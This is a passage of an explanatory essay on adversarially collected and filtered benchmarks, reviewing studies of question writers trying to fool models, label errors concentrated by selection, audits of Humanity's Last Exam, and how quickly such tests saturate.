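Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) do show this experimentally in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned 741 question writers from Mechanical Turk to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions with no model. All three worked from the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. For each passage, they wrote five questions whose answers were phrases in the text.

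All writers earned $0.75 per passage. Those in the two adversarial groups earned another $0.15 for every question the model got wrong, so they could double their pay. Other workers checked about a fifth of the questions. If at least 20% of a writer's checked questions were faulty, Kaushik and colleagues discarded all of that writer's work. The project took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced more than 150,000 questions.

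For each passage with at least one question that had fooled BERT, they counted those questions and put the same number of questions about that passage in each of three sets. The "fooled" set contains all the questions that fooled BERT. The "random" set is a random sample of the questions people wrote to fool BERT, whether or not they succeeded. The "standard" set contains questions from the group that had no model. Comparing the standard and random sets shows the effect of asking people to fool a model, and comparing the random and fooled sets shows the effect of keeping only the questions that succeeded.

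| Questions that begin with | Standard | Random | Fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| "When" | 148 | 103 | 50 |
| "Who" | 220 | 182 | 159 |
| "What" | 416 | 492 | 587 |

Each set in the table has 1,130 development questions. "When" questions fell by two thirds. A little under half of that fall came from what people chose to write, and the rest came from selection. The ELECTRA sets followed the same pattern, as questions about dates fell from 223 to 157 to 86 out of 1,456. Kaushik and colleagues suspect that both models were already good at dates, and that writers noticed and stopped asking about them.

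Bowman and Dahl had predicted this kind of loss. If a later model failed every "when" question, it would lose 13 points on the standard set but only 4 on the fooled set. Counting only questions that begin with "when" may exaggerate the change in content, since "In what year did she die?" tests the same skill as "When did she die?" Kaushik and colleagues also sorted 100 questions from each set by subject, and for BERT the results showed a change in the same direction.

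Writers also tried out different kinds of questions. In the samples of 100, numerical reasoning featured in 7 of the standard questions, 18 of the random ones and 11 of the ones that fooled the model. For ELECTRA, the three counts were nearly equal. Some writers ignored instructions not to ask about the text itself and asked, for example, which number was one digit less than the largest number in the passage. Such questions may fool a model, but they have little to do with understanding an encyclopedia article.

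### What happened when models trained on the questions

Kaushik and colleagues mainly wanted to find out which questions make better training data. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA ten times on each set and tested them on questions from other projects.

Adversarial training data helped with other adversarial questions. When RoBERTa was trained on the fooled set instead of the standard set, the share of questions it answered exactly right rose from 40.0% to 46.3% on questions people had written to fool BiDAF (an older reading-comprehension model), from 20.0% to 30.2% on those written to fool BERT, and from 12.8% to 21.9% on those written to fool RoBERTa.

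The results were different on 12 reading-comprehension datasets from a 2019 competition, which covered subjects from biomedicine to school textbooks. BERT did significantly better on nine of them after training on standard questions, and the difference was more than ten points on six.

| Training questions (BERT group) | BERT | ELECTRA | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 33.2 | 35.9 | 43.9 |
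| Random | 30.2 | 34.5 | 42.6 |
| Fooled | 23.4 | 29.5 | 38.0 |

The trained models scored one to three points lower when question writers tried to fool BERT, and another five to seven points lower when only the questions that fooled it were kept. Selection therefore lowered scores much more than adversarial writing did, and ANLI's test sets depend on the same selection.

DROP, a reading-comprehension set heavy in arithmetic, was an exception. RoBERTa scored 24.4% on it after standard training, 34.1% after training on the fooled set and 38.1% after training on the random set. DROP is partly adversarial, so it is closer to the adversarial data than the other datasets are.

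All of this is only indirect evidence about test sets. A training set does not have to represent the whole task, because a model can learn the missing skills elsewhere. If the fooled set has few questions about dates, a model that already understands dates from pretraining loses little by training on it. But if a test set leaves out a skill, that skill goes unmeasured. A training set can also fail for reasons that would not spoil a test. For example, 11,000 very hard questions may be too few to teach a model much, yet still measure its ability well.

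The same experiment provides some direct evidence, because Kaushik and colleagues also held out questions of each kind for testing. On the fooled test set, the version of RoBERTa trained on fooled questions scored highest (49.2%), followed by those trained on random questions (48.0%) and standard ones (42.9%). On the standard test set the order was reversed, with scores of 67.9%, 72.5% and 74.4%. The ranking on the 12 outside datasets matched the one on the standard test. The versions of BERT and ELECTRA with standard training also came last on the fooled test but first on the standard test and on the outside average.

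Each test favours a model trained on the same kind of question, and most of the outside datasets, like the standard questions, were written without a target model. Three versions of one model are also limited evidence about leaderboards. Even so, choosing the version of RoBERTa with the best score on the fooled test would have meant choosing the worst of the three for most other reading-comprehension datasets.

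### Learning both kinds of question

An earlier experiment is more favourable to adversarial questions. *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) started from SQuAD and had people write questions against three successively stronger models, BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. A question entered the dataset only if the model got it wrong. Writers succeeded 59.4% of the time against BiDAF, 47.1% against BERT and 44.0% against RoBERTa. The dataset contains 12,000 questions per model, 10,000 of them for training.

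Bartolo and colleagues then trained new copies of RoBERTa on different mixtures. The scores below are F1.

| RoBERTa's training questions | Score on SQuAD | Score on questions written to fool RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 from SQuAD | 82.8 | 22.1 |
| 10,000 written to fool BiDAF | 80.0 | 39.9 |
| 10,000 written to fool BERT | 75.1 | 38.8 |
| 10,000 written to fool RoBERTa | 72.1 | 41.0 |
| All of SQuAD (87,599) | 86.3 | 26.7 |
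| All of SQuAD and those written to fool RoBERTa | 86.5 | 45.9 |
| All of SQuAD and all three adversarial sets | 86.9 | 52.7 |

When RoBERTa was trained on adversarial questions alone, its SQuAD score fell further the stronger the model those questions were written to fool. Bartolo and colleagues took this as a sign that the questions were moving away from SQuAD's, although they acknowledge that such data may be hard for models to learn from. When they added the adversarial questions to SQuAD's training data, RoBERTa gained as much as 26 points on the hardest questions and lost nothing on SQuAD. BERT also improved on the hardest questions without losing accuracy on SQuAD. BiDAF kept its SQuAD score but learned little from the new questions.

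One model can therefore learn to answer both kinds of question, which is good evidence that the adversarial questions belong to the task. But the drop from 82.8 to 72.1 suggests that the adversarial questions alone don't represent the task.

Kaushik and colleagues also tried mixing their questions with 23,100 ordinary ones. RoBERTa kept nearly the same score on ordinary questions from the original source, much as it had on SQuAD. Its average over the 12 outside datasets was 46.6% with the ordinary questions alone, 47.7% with standard questions added, 47.0% with random ones and 42.2% with questions that had fooled a model. BERT, which started much lower, gained from all three additions. Mixing protects performance on the kind of question the ordinary data covers, but it may not do so elsewhere.

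Bartolo and colleagues also examined what 100 sampled questions from each dataset required. The passage states the answer almost word for word for 57% of the SQuAD questions, but for only 8% of those written to fool BiDAF. The adversarial questions involve more paraphrase, more outside knowledge and more combining of separate facts. A small number are about space and time, which are rare topics in SQuAD questions. Bartolo and colleagues describe the adversarial questions as more diverse overall. Adversarial writing can therefore add skills to a test as well as remove them.

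The kinds of questions people wrote also depended on the model they were trying to fool. Comparisons, such as which of two things is larger, made up 11% of the questions written to fool BiDAF, but only 1% and 3% of those written to fool BERT and RoBERTa. Bartolo and colleagues think this is because BiDAF was worse at comparisons. All three adversarial sets also had fewer answers that were dates, names or numbers than SQuAD, which fits the later finding about "when" questions.

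SQuAD's questions also came from crowdworkers with habits of their own, so it is not a neutral standard of reading comprehension. Natural Questions, which consists of queries people typed into Google, offers an outside comparison, and 42% of its sampled questions had an answer stated almost word for word. By that measure, SQuAD has too many such questions and the adversarial set has too few, with the adversarial set about twice as far off. But search queries may also be a poor guide to what a reader should be able to do, because people ask a search engine the sort of thing they expect it to answer.

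### Twenty rounds instead of one

Both reading-comprehension projects collected each adversarial set against a fixed model. Supporters of Dynabench could reply that the benefits depend on updating the model. Eric Wallace and colleagues tested this across 20 rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. One group wrote against a fixed model, another against an updated model, and a third without a model. Each group produced 11,000 hypotheses, of which about 7,000 passed checking.

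To make so many rounds feasible, Wallace and colleagues used only ten premises, all paragraphs from old books, and only two labels, entailment and non-entailment. One paragraph described someone cutting wires to length, and another recounted experiments on yellow fever. Using so few premises let the models improve quickly, as they might over years of larger-scale data collection.

For the test, three of the researchers wrote 680 examples about the same paragraphs, and five outside experts wrote 320 more. Both groups worked without a target model. They aimed for a range of difficult reasoning, guided partly by the categories from the ANLI classification. The researchers dropped 21 examples that too many crowdworkers labelled differently.

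Ordinary data produced the best model for the first four rounds, but adding more of it then helped little. After 20 rounds, RoBERTa scored 84.4% when trained on data from the updated target. It made 26% fewer errors than when trained on ordinary data, which implies a score of about 79% with ordinary data. Its score with data from the fixed target fell between these two. People scored 93.2%. With a different model, ALBERT, the three kinds of data ranked in the same order, but the gaps were smaller.

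| | No model | Fixed target | Updated target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT's accuracy on the experts' test (%) | 83.1 | 84.6 | 85.8 |
| Different words used in the hypotheses | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| Similarity of each hypothesis to its closest match | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Accuracy of a hypothesis-only model (%) | 75.4 | 69.3 | 69.7 |

These results are the strongest evidence against the claim that adversarial collection must narrow a dataset. Writers facing a repeatedly updated model used the widest vocabulary, and their hypotheses were the least alike. They also left fewer artefacts than writers with no model. Writers facing a fixed model also used a wider vocabulary than writers with no model, but their hypotheses were slightly more alike. The difference is small, but it suggests that repeated updating matters for variety.

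The study supports only limited conclusions about test sets. Wallace and colleagues kept every hypothesis that passed the checks, including those the target model got right, so their data resembles Kaushik and colleagues' random set more than the fooled set. The experts' test was deliberately hard, which may favour models trained on hard examples. The advantage also did not extend beyond the ten paragraphs. On HANS and on MultiNLI's unfamiliar genres, models trained on the three kinds of data scored about the same as one another and as the original model.

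The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Kaushik and colleagues found ordinary data better than adversarial data in a single round of collection, and Wallace and colleagues found the same for their first four rounds. With further rounds, adversarial data did better on new examples about the same texts, but neither study found that it had a general advantage on ordinary data from other sources. Adversarial writing over many rounds seems a reasonable way to gather varied material if the unsuccessful attempts are kept. ANLI stopped after three rounds, and its test sets left out the unsuccessful attempts.

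### Agreement with other benchmarks

Counting question types requires someone to decide which types matter. Social scientists also check tests using only scores. A test has convergent validity if its scores agree with those from other tests of the same thing, and discriminant validity if they agree less with scores from tests of different things. For example, a new arithmetic test should rank pupils in much the same order as existing arithmetic tests, and its ranking should be less similar to a spelling test's.

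In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to 56 benchmarks, on which they ran 53 models from 31 families. No benchmark has proved valid enough to serve as the standard, so they grouped benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, such as reasoning or knowledge, and compared whole groups. For every pair of benchmarks, they calculated how closely the two model rankings matched. They excluded four saturated benchmarks and four whose scores depended too much on answer format, which left 48.

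Benchmarks of the same ability generally ranked models similarly. But rankings on reasoning benchmarks matched those on knowledge benchmarks about as well as they matched those on other reasoning benchmarks, so there was little evidence that the two groups measure different things. Desai and colleagues found similar results when they separated models released before and after October 2024.

Desai and colleagues sorted benchmarks by format into multiple choice, short answers that must match a reference, and free responses graded by another model. In a statistical model that included both format and concept, sharing a format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a concept (0.275 against 0.138).

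They also tested whether individual benchmarks belonged in their groups. Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ, the social bias test, agreed more with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks. When a passage leaves the question open, a model may name a person because it is prejudiced or because it reasons poorly, and BBQ scores both the same way.

Makers of an adversarial benchmark could run the same check, because Desai and colleagues have released their data. For example, someone with a new NLI test could run it on some of the same models and see whether its ranking agrees with those of ordinary benchmarks for similar skills. Desai and colleagues did not separate the adversarially selected benchmarks in their collection, such as HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, from the rest.

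A more informative design would compare two tasks, NLI and reading comprehension, each with an ordinary test set and one selected against the same target model. If selection preserved the tasks, model rankings on the two NLI sets should be more similar than rankings on the two selected sets. If rankings on the two selected sets were the most similar, scores on those sets would depend more on the target model than on the task. All four sets would need the same scoring format because format strongly affects the rankings.

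Selection can also determine the format of examples. *HellaSwag* (2019) tried endings of one, two and three sentences for its how-to articles. Adversarial filtering reduced BERT's accuracy to 35% with one-sentence endings, 40% with two and 50% with three, where guessing would score 25%. The paper chose two sentences as a compromise that was hard for models and easy for people. The length of the endings therefore depended partly on what was difficult for BERT, even though following instructions doesn't require endings of exactly two sentences.

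Agreement between rankings is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all the tests may track general ability. Desai and colleagues did not correct for this and suggest that future work should. Low agreement is ambiguous too, because two benchmarks may define the same concept differently and both be valid.

Model rankings can't show that a test omits a skill if all the models are equally good at it. Suppose all 53 models handle dates equally well. Removing every question about dates would leave their order unchanged, and the shortened test would agree with other benchmarks as well as before. The omission would matter only when someone tested a model that was bad at dates. To find it earlier, benchmark makers have to decide in advance which skills the task requires and count how many examples of each remain after selection.

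## Whether hard examples have reliable labels

Wrong labels can make a test set's scores misleading even if it covers the whole task. Every large benchmark has some wrong labels, and a few do little harm on an ordinary test set. Adversarial selection concentrates them because it keeps the examples that a model appears to fail, including mislabelled ones that the model answered correctly.

Suppose a share e of the labels in a pool is wrong. The target model really errs on a share m of the correctly labelled examples, and the scorer marks it wrong on all the mislabelled ones. Then

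share of failures with wrong labels = e ÷ (e + (1 − e) × m)

In a pool of 10,000 examples with a label error rate e of 2%, 200 labels are wrong. If the model's error rate m is 5%, it makes 490 real errors on the other 9,800 examples. A filter that keeps only the model's apparent failures keeps these 490 examples and the 200 mislabeled ones, so 29% of the 690 have wrong labels. The last column of the table shows what happens if checkers find and remove four fifths of the wrong labels.

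| Target's real error rate (m) | Real errors | Wrong labels among failures | Wrong labels after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,960 | 9% | 2% |
| 5% | 490 | 29% | 7.5% |
| 1% | 98 | 67% | 29% |

The problem grows as models improve, because real errors become rarer while the number of wrong labels stays the same. On the unchecked set for a target with a 5% error rate, a perfect model would score 71%, and a reader who trusted the labels would conclude that it could still improve substantially.

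The formula is somewhat pessimistic, because a model trained on labels from the same annotators may have learned to repeat their mistakes. If the target model repeated half of those mistakes, the 29% would fall to 17%.

A recent project on word senses shows how high the share of unreliable labels can be. The task is to decide which dictionary sense a word has in a given sentence. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) started from 4,917 test items whose labels other researchers had already corrected once. They flagged the 363 items on which at least six of eight versions of GPT-5.5 disputed the label, and three professional lexicographers reviewed each one independently. The reviewers changed 211 labels and kept 96. The other 56 items were excluded because the reviewers could not answer them or could not agree. If the flagged items had been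 made into a test set with the labels they had before this review, the experts would have supported only about a quarter of those labels.

One of the sentences referred to talks over "the past week". The original label for "week" was the sense of seven days starting on a Sunday. All three reviewers chose the more general sense of any seven days in a row, so a model that gave the same answer as the reviewers would have been marked wrong.

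Philippov and colleagues warn that these figures are not an error rate for the whole benchmark, since the reviewers saw only items that the models disputed. The corrections may also favour language models. A label could change only where GPT-5.5 disagreed with it, and the reviewers' screen highlighted senses that the earlier annotation or the automated systems had marked as plausible, without showing which source had marked them. Still, the reviewers found hundreds of bad labels by checking only 7% of the items. Because a model's failures can include many wrong labels, collecting them is useful for finding labelling errors but risky for building a test.

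### Mistakes, unclear instructions and real disagreement

The formula treats every label as right or wrong. Bowman and Dahl distinguish between careless mistakes, unclear instructions and legitimate disagreement because each needs a different remedy. Williams and colleagues found examples of the first two when they classified ANLI's development sets.

One context in the dataset explains how to limbo with a long pole, and the hypothesis is that limbo is a type of dance. The official label is "neutral", but the linguist who classified the pairs disagreed. Asking more people to label a pair usually catches a mistake like this, because several people are unlikely to make the same one.

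More votes don't help when the instructions leave something out. Another context describes the 2004 film *Toolbox Murders*, a remake of a 1978 film of the same name. The writer's hypothesis was that *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 and 15 years old. The writer labelled it as entailed because the year was 2019, and both checkers agreed. The target model answered "contradiction". By 2026 the films are 48 and 22 years old, so a model that goes by today's date would also answer "contradiction" and be marked wrong. A rule about what date to assume would fix this. Bowman and Dahl expect careful planning and pilot studies to settle most problems of this kind before collection starts.

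Neither remedy works when people understand the instructions and pay attention but still read the text differently, as they might when asked whether a burrito is a sandwich. Such disagreement is common. Bowman and Dahl cite a finding that 36% of the short-answer annotations in Natural Questions differ significantly from the majority answer.

A filter that collects a model's failures also collects these disputed examples. Suppose 20% of the examples are ambiguous, the share Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found in NLI data, and a model's answers differ from the majority label on 30% of the ambiguous examples and 5% of the rest. The ambiguous examples then make up 60% of the model's apparent failures, although its answers to them may not be wrong.

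### Agreement falls as the target improves

Phang and colleagues, who also found unstable rankings in their experiments with 18 target models, tested whether filtering has this effect. Five workers had labelled each SNLI and MultiNLI example that the researchers ran through the filter, so the researchers could compare how much the workers agreed on examples AFLite removed in its first pass and on those it kept.

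In both datasets, agreement was high on the examples AFLite removed, whichever model was the target. Agreement was lower on the examples it kept, and fell almost steadily as the target got stronger. The number of examples kept did not shrink as steadily, so the fall in agreement does not simply reflect smaller test sets.

Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the low-agreement examples were ambiguous, mislabelled, or clear but hard enough that careless workers got them wrong. Test makers would want to keep only the last kind. The earlier finding that people's accuracy on SNLI fell by ten points after AFLite filtering fits all three explanations. Phang and colleagues do not expect a more varied group of target models to help, because agreement fell with every kind of target they tried.

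Low-agreement examples can still be useful if the scoring allows for disagreement. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski argued that researchers should compare a model with the whole spread of human answers, as did the later ChaosNLI paper, which collected many people's labels for the same NLI examples. Phang and colleagues suggest building such a benchmark by finding the examples on which people disagree, collecting more labels for them, and asking models to predict how the answers divide.

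For example, suppose 60% of people label a pair "neutral" and 40% label it "entailment". Under ordinary accuracy, "neutral" gets full marks and "entailment" gets none. A simple alternative is to have the model assign a probability to each label and to score the overlap with the human split. A model that gives 55% to "neutral" and 45% to "entailment" would score 0.95. One that gives 100% to "neutral" would score 0.60, and one that gives 100% to "entailment" 0.40.

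Scoring a model against the spread of human answers takes many more labels than benchmarks usually have. If five people drawn at random vote on the same pair, the less popular label wins the majority almost a third of the time. With a hundred voters, that happens about 2% of the time. Careless votes also become part of the target, so a model could gain points by predicting people's mistakes. Bowman and Dahl therefore want the labels to come from trustworthy annotators. The method also suits only questions on which informed people can reasonably differ. If most people get a calculation wrong, the spread of their answers is a poor guide to what a model should say.

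### Why ANLI has few wrong labels

ANLI provides the best evidence that an adversarial test can have good labels. The linguist who classified its development sets disputed 3.3% of the official labels in the first round, 2.5% in the second and 2.2% in the third. The share stayed level or fell slightly, although the formula predicts that wrong labels become a larger share of failures as the target improves.

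ANLI's checkers ruled out between a third and a half of the apparent model errors. Without this checking, many of the test set's labels would have been doubtful, much as the formula predicts.

The checkers must have let very few wrong labels through. In the later rounds, about 8% of the hypotheses were verified model errors. At that rate, for only 2.5% of a test set to be mislabelled, the checkers can have passed wrong labels on no more than about 0.2% of all hypotheses.

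The 2% to 3% covers only outright errors, because Williams and colleagues gave pairs with more than one reasonable label a separate tag. In one of those pairs, the question is whether a film from 2012 is "7 years old this year", and the answer depends on today's date and the month the film was first shown. The figures also reflect the judgment of one linguist, whose main job was to identify the reasoning that led to each official label. The linguist therefore worked from the label, and people find it easier to accept an answer they can see than to reach it themselves. A second expert who labelled the pairs without seeing the official labels might have disputed more of those labels.

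Even so, ANLI's labels are much more reliable than the AFLite results would suggest, and the timing of the checks probably explains much of the difference. The workers who labelled SNLI and MultiNLI voted before Phang and colleagues filtered the examples, and nobody rechecked the ones that remained. ANLI's checkers worked on examples that had already fooled the model, where bad labels are concentrated. Checking after selection is also cheaper. In the pool of 10,000 examples, only 690 are left to check at that stage, so the same budget would pay for about fourteen times as many votes on each.

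This method needs people who can tell whether a label is right. Ordinary workers can judge whether a report about a motorcyclist hitting a lamppost implies that the lamppost was stationary. As models improve, test makers turn to questions that only a few specialists can answer, and whose labels are much harder to check.

### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

The best-known case is Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge across many academic subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, released it in January 2025. According to Scale AI, nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed questions, and most of the contributors were active researchers or professors.

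*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) required contributors to try each question on several leading models, including GPT-4o and o1, before submitting it. Every model had to get an exact-answer question wrong, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right, to allow for a lucky guess. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed the filter.

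Reviewers with graduate degrees then assessed the questions in their own fields. They did not have to verify a full solution if that would take more than five minutes. The organisers selected 3,000 questions for the first release, then offered a bounty for reports of errors and later cut the public set to 2,500.

A question with a wrong answer key would pass this filter easily, because a model that answered correctly would appear to fail. About 19% of attempts passed, so if 3% of attempts had wrong keys, wrong keys would make up about 16% of the questions that passed. This is a rough estimate, because contributors may have tried several versions of the same question. The reviewers then had to find the wrong keys, but they could approve a question without solving it, whereas ANLI's checkers had to choose a label for every pair they saw.

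### What the audits found

FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for science, used human reviewers and AI analysis to audit the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It judged about 29% of the answers to be incorrect or misleading in light of published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of vetted questions. The match with the 29% in the worked example is a coincidence.

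A team at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, checked all of Humanity's Last Exam in *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Outside experts assessed each question, its answer and the contributor's explanation, and several leading models attempted each question eight times. Internal experts then made the final decision. When a question was faulty but repairable, two teams independently proposed corrections, and the internal experts chose one or combined them.

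The team passed 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and classed the other 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect scoring, so not all of the 1,143 revised questions had wrong answers. The uncertain questions include many in physics, engineering and the humanities, where the team often could not establish whether an answer was right.

They then tested models on the original and corrected versions. The scores below cover text-only questions, and the last two columns cover only those where they had changed the question or the answer.

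| Model | All questions, original (%) | All questions, corrected (%) | Changed questions, original (%) | Changed questions, corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
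| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

For five of the seven models, the gain on all questions is about 26% of the gain on the changed questions. This implies that Zhai and colleagues changed the question or the answer for roughly 26% of the text-only exam. The true share of bad questions could be lower, because some changes only fixed notation or formatting, or higher, because the uncertain questions may include more wrong answers.

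The errors lowered every model's score by 8 to 12 points but didn't change the order of the models, apart from breaking one tie. The original exam was therefore a poor measure of these models' knowledge but a reasonable guide to their ranking. This gives some support to using adversarial tests as leaderboards, though the comparison included only seven models, and the gaps between several of them were wide.

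The corrections also need scrutiny. Grok scored 43% on the corrected questions, but its results imply a score of about 24% on the unchanged ones. One possible reason is that the unchanged questions include the uncertain ones, some of which may still have wrong answers. Another is that the corrections are biased towards answers that models tend to give. Models helped to flag questions and suggest repairs, although human experts made the decisions. Gemini did about equally well on both groups, so the second explanation can't fully explain Grok's gap.

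One correction shows how hard it can be to tell a wrong answer from a legitimate disagreement. Speculative decoding speeds up a language model by having a "draft" model propose words for a "target" model to accept or reject. The question was what share of the words the target should accept if both are the same model. The original answer was slightly less than all of them, because the two run different calculations on the hardware and rounding makes their results differ a little. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to all of them, which is correct in theory. An engineer who has run such a system might well defend the original answer. The disagreement is at least partly due to the question, which did not specify whether it was about theory or practice.

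### The makers' reply and the 2026 revision

Phan and colleagues responded in a revised version of their paper. From their own audits, they estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the exam's answers. In a further review of biology, chemistry and health questions, the figure was about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to count a question as disputed. They argue that an audit needs several experts per question because a single reviewer can also be wrong. They add that some questions draw on contributors' own research experience, which a search of the published literature may not confirm.

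This is a fair criticism of any audit that relies on one reviewer or on published papers alone, and the choice of rule could explain much of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 29%. Even the lower figures are serious. If experts are right to dispute 15% of the answers, a model that knew everything would score about 85%. The disputed share is also several times higher than in ANLI, although the figures aren't strictly comparable because the exam's can include questions with more than one defensible answer.

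The makers also announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep updating with corrections and new questions. The exam's peer-reviewed version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), appeared in *Nature* in January.

By October 2026 there was also HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, replaced the original exam with it in its combined index. With fewer questions to check, the same budget buys two and a half times as much expert attention for each one, but a smaller, better-balanced set does not necessarily have more reliable answers. Zhai and colleagues passed only 668 of the original 2,500 questions unchanged. If HLE-Diamond draws only on the original exam, they either revised or could not verify at least 332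 of its questions, though for some of these only the explanation was at fault.

Dropping the questions that every current model fails would remove many questions with wrong official answers, but it would also remove the hardest sound ones. Reviewing only those questions, as Philippov and colleagues did with word senses, would keep the sound ones but miss questions where models give the same wrong answer as the key. Auditing a random sample would avoid both problems. Having several experts solve each of 200 randomly chosen questions without seeing the official answer would be enough to distinguish an error rate of 5% from one of 15%.

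## Whether adversarial test sets last longer and detect smaller differences

Even with accurate labels, a benchmark stops being useful once all the good models score about the same. Nie and colleagues wanted ANLI to outlast GLUE, and Kiela and colleagues hoped that adversarial datasets would last long enough to justify their higher price. Several of these datasets are now old enough that we can check whether they have lasted.

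### From SWAG to Humanity's Last Exam

SWAG (2018) asks a model to choose what happens next in a short scene. Its makers used adversarial filtering to pick wrong endings that models of the time had trouble ruling out. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) reports that most models did poorly on SWAG when it appeared, but that it was soon "solved" after Google introduced BERT that October. The wrong endings had been chosen to be hard for older models, and BERT was a different kind of model.

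HellaSwag followed in 2019 and used newer models in its filter. Chizhov and colleagues report that people scored about 95% and the best models of the time less than 50%. By 2025 Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, was scoring 79%, but because of artefacts in the answer options, high scores are no longer strong evidence of commonsense reasoning.

ANLI has held out much longer. When it appeared, the best score on its third round was 48.3%, from XLNet. GPT-3 did little better than chance on ANLI in 2020. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, tested six Llama and Mistral models on the third round's development set, and even the largest, Llama 3.1 405B, stayed below 70%. On some other NLI benchmarks, the best scores were between 80% and 90%. The highest of six scores in Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026), in *The ROI of Small Examples*, was 66.8, for Gemma 3 27B. (They report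 macro-F1, an average over the three labels that is usually close to accuracy.)

This is the best record of any adversarial NLI set, but it is weaker evidence of durability than it looks. Gemma 3 27B is far behind the best models of 2026, which may do much better. ANLI may also have stayed unsaturated partly because developers weren't working on it, and not only because it is hard. They had little reason to improve on it, because they had stopped reporting it. Madaan and colleagues found that, among the papers announcing major large language models, only GPT-3's gave an NLI score.

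The test conditions also changed, because XLNet trained on ANLI's 163,000 training examples while Gemma saw only 24 examples in its prompt. The true improvement is therefore probably larger than the rise from 48% to 67% suggests. However, some of the answers still marked wrong may be defensible. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 of the largest Llama model's mistakes on MultiNLI and found some ambiguity in every one. They did not do the same for ANLI, so nobody knows how much room for improvement is left there.

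Humanity's Last Exam, whose contributors could submit only questions that leading models had failed, has had the opposite history. Every major developer has competed on it. The best score was 8% in early 2025, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools, which may account for part of the rise. Even a perfect model would score only about 85% if the answers that experts dispute are wrong and stay uncorrected, so scores rose through most of the exam's usable range in 22 months.

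### Hard tests that nobody filtered

To judge whether filtering helped, we need to know how long similar tests lasted without it. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) traces scores on MMLU and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that models must fix. Akhtar and colleagues give early and later scores for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions meant to be hard even for someone with a search engine. Bowman helped create GPQA.

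The last column of the table shows how much the odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) grew. Odds make it easier to compare tests with different starting scores, because gaining ten points is much harder near the top of the scale than in the middle.

| Test | Chosen by models' errors? | Early score (%) | Later score (%) | Time between | Growth in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
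| Humanity's Last Exam | Yes | 8.0 | 74.2 | 22 months | 33 times |
| SWE-bench Verified | No | 49.0 | 97.0 | 21 months | 34 times |
| GPQA Diamond | No | 38.8 | 87.7 | up to 2 years | 11 times |
| MMLU | No | 43.9 | 91.8 | 55 months | 14 times |

Models improved on Humanity's Last Exam about as fast as on SWE-bench Verified. The exam has more room for improvement left mainly because scores on it started lower. The odds of a correct answer on the exam grew roughly sevenfold each year, and at that rate, starting at 8% instead of 50% adds about fifteen months. Filtering can guarantee a low first score, but this comparison gives no evidence that it slows progress afterwards.

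The comparison is rough because the tests cover different skills and developers cared about them to different degrees. MMLU's slow rise happened mostly in an earlier period, so it does not show that unfiltered tests last longer. Scores on SWE-bench Verified may also be inflated. Akhtar and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that these scores increasingly reflect exposure to the relevant code during training.

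A fair test of adversarial filtering would draw two sets from the same pool of questions, one filtered and one random, freeze them on the same day, and score each new model on both. Humanity's Last Exam could have come close to this by keeping a random sample of the questions it rejected because models could answer them. Models would probably have scored much higher on that sample from the start, but it would have shown whether filtering extended the exam's useful life or only lowered the initial scores.

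### Saturation across 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues offer broader evidence. Their saturation index compares the gap between the first and fifth models on a leaderboard with the noise in that gap:

index = exp(−(gap ÷ standard error of the gap)²)

An index near 0 means the test still separates the leading models, and an index near 1 means it does not. The noise calculation uses the square root of each test's size, so that a few enormous tests don't dominate the results. The 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam therefore count as 50. The last column below uses the full number of examples instead. By the usual convention, a gap of about two standard errors or more is unlikely to be due to chance.

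| Benchmark | Examples | Gap, first to fifth (points) | Index | Gap in ordinary standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | 8.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | 4.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | 2.9 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 1.4 |
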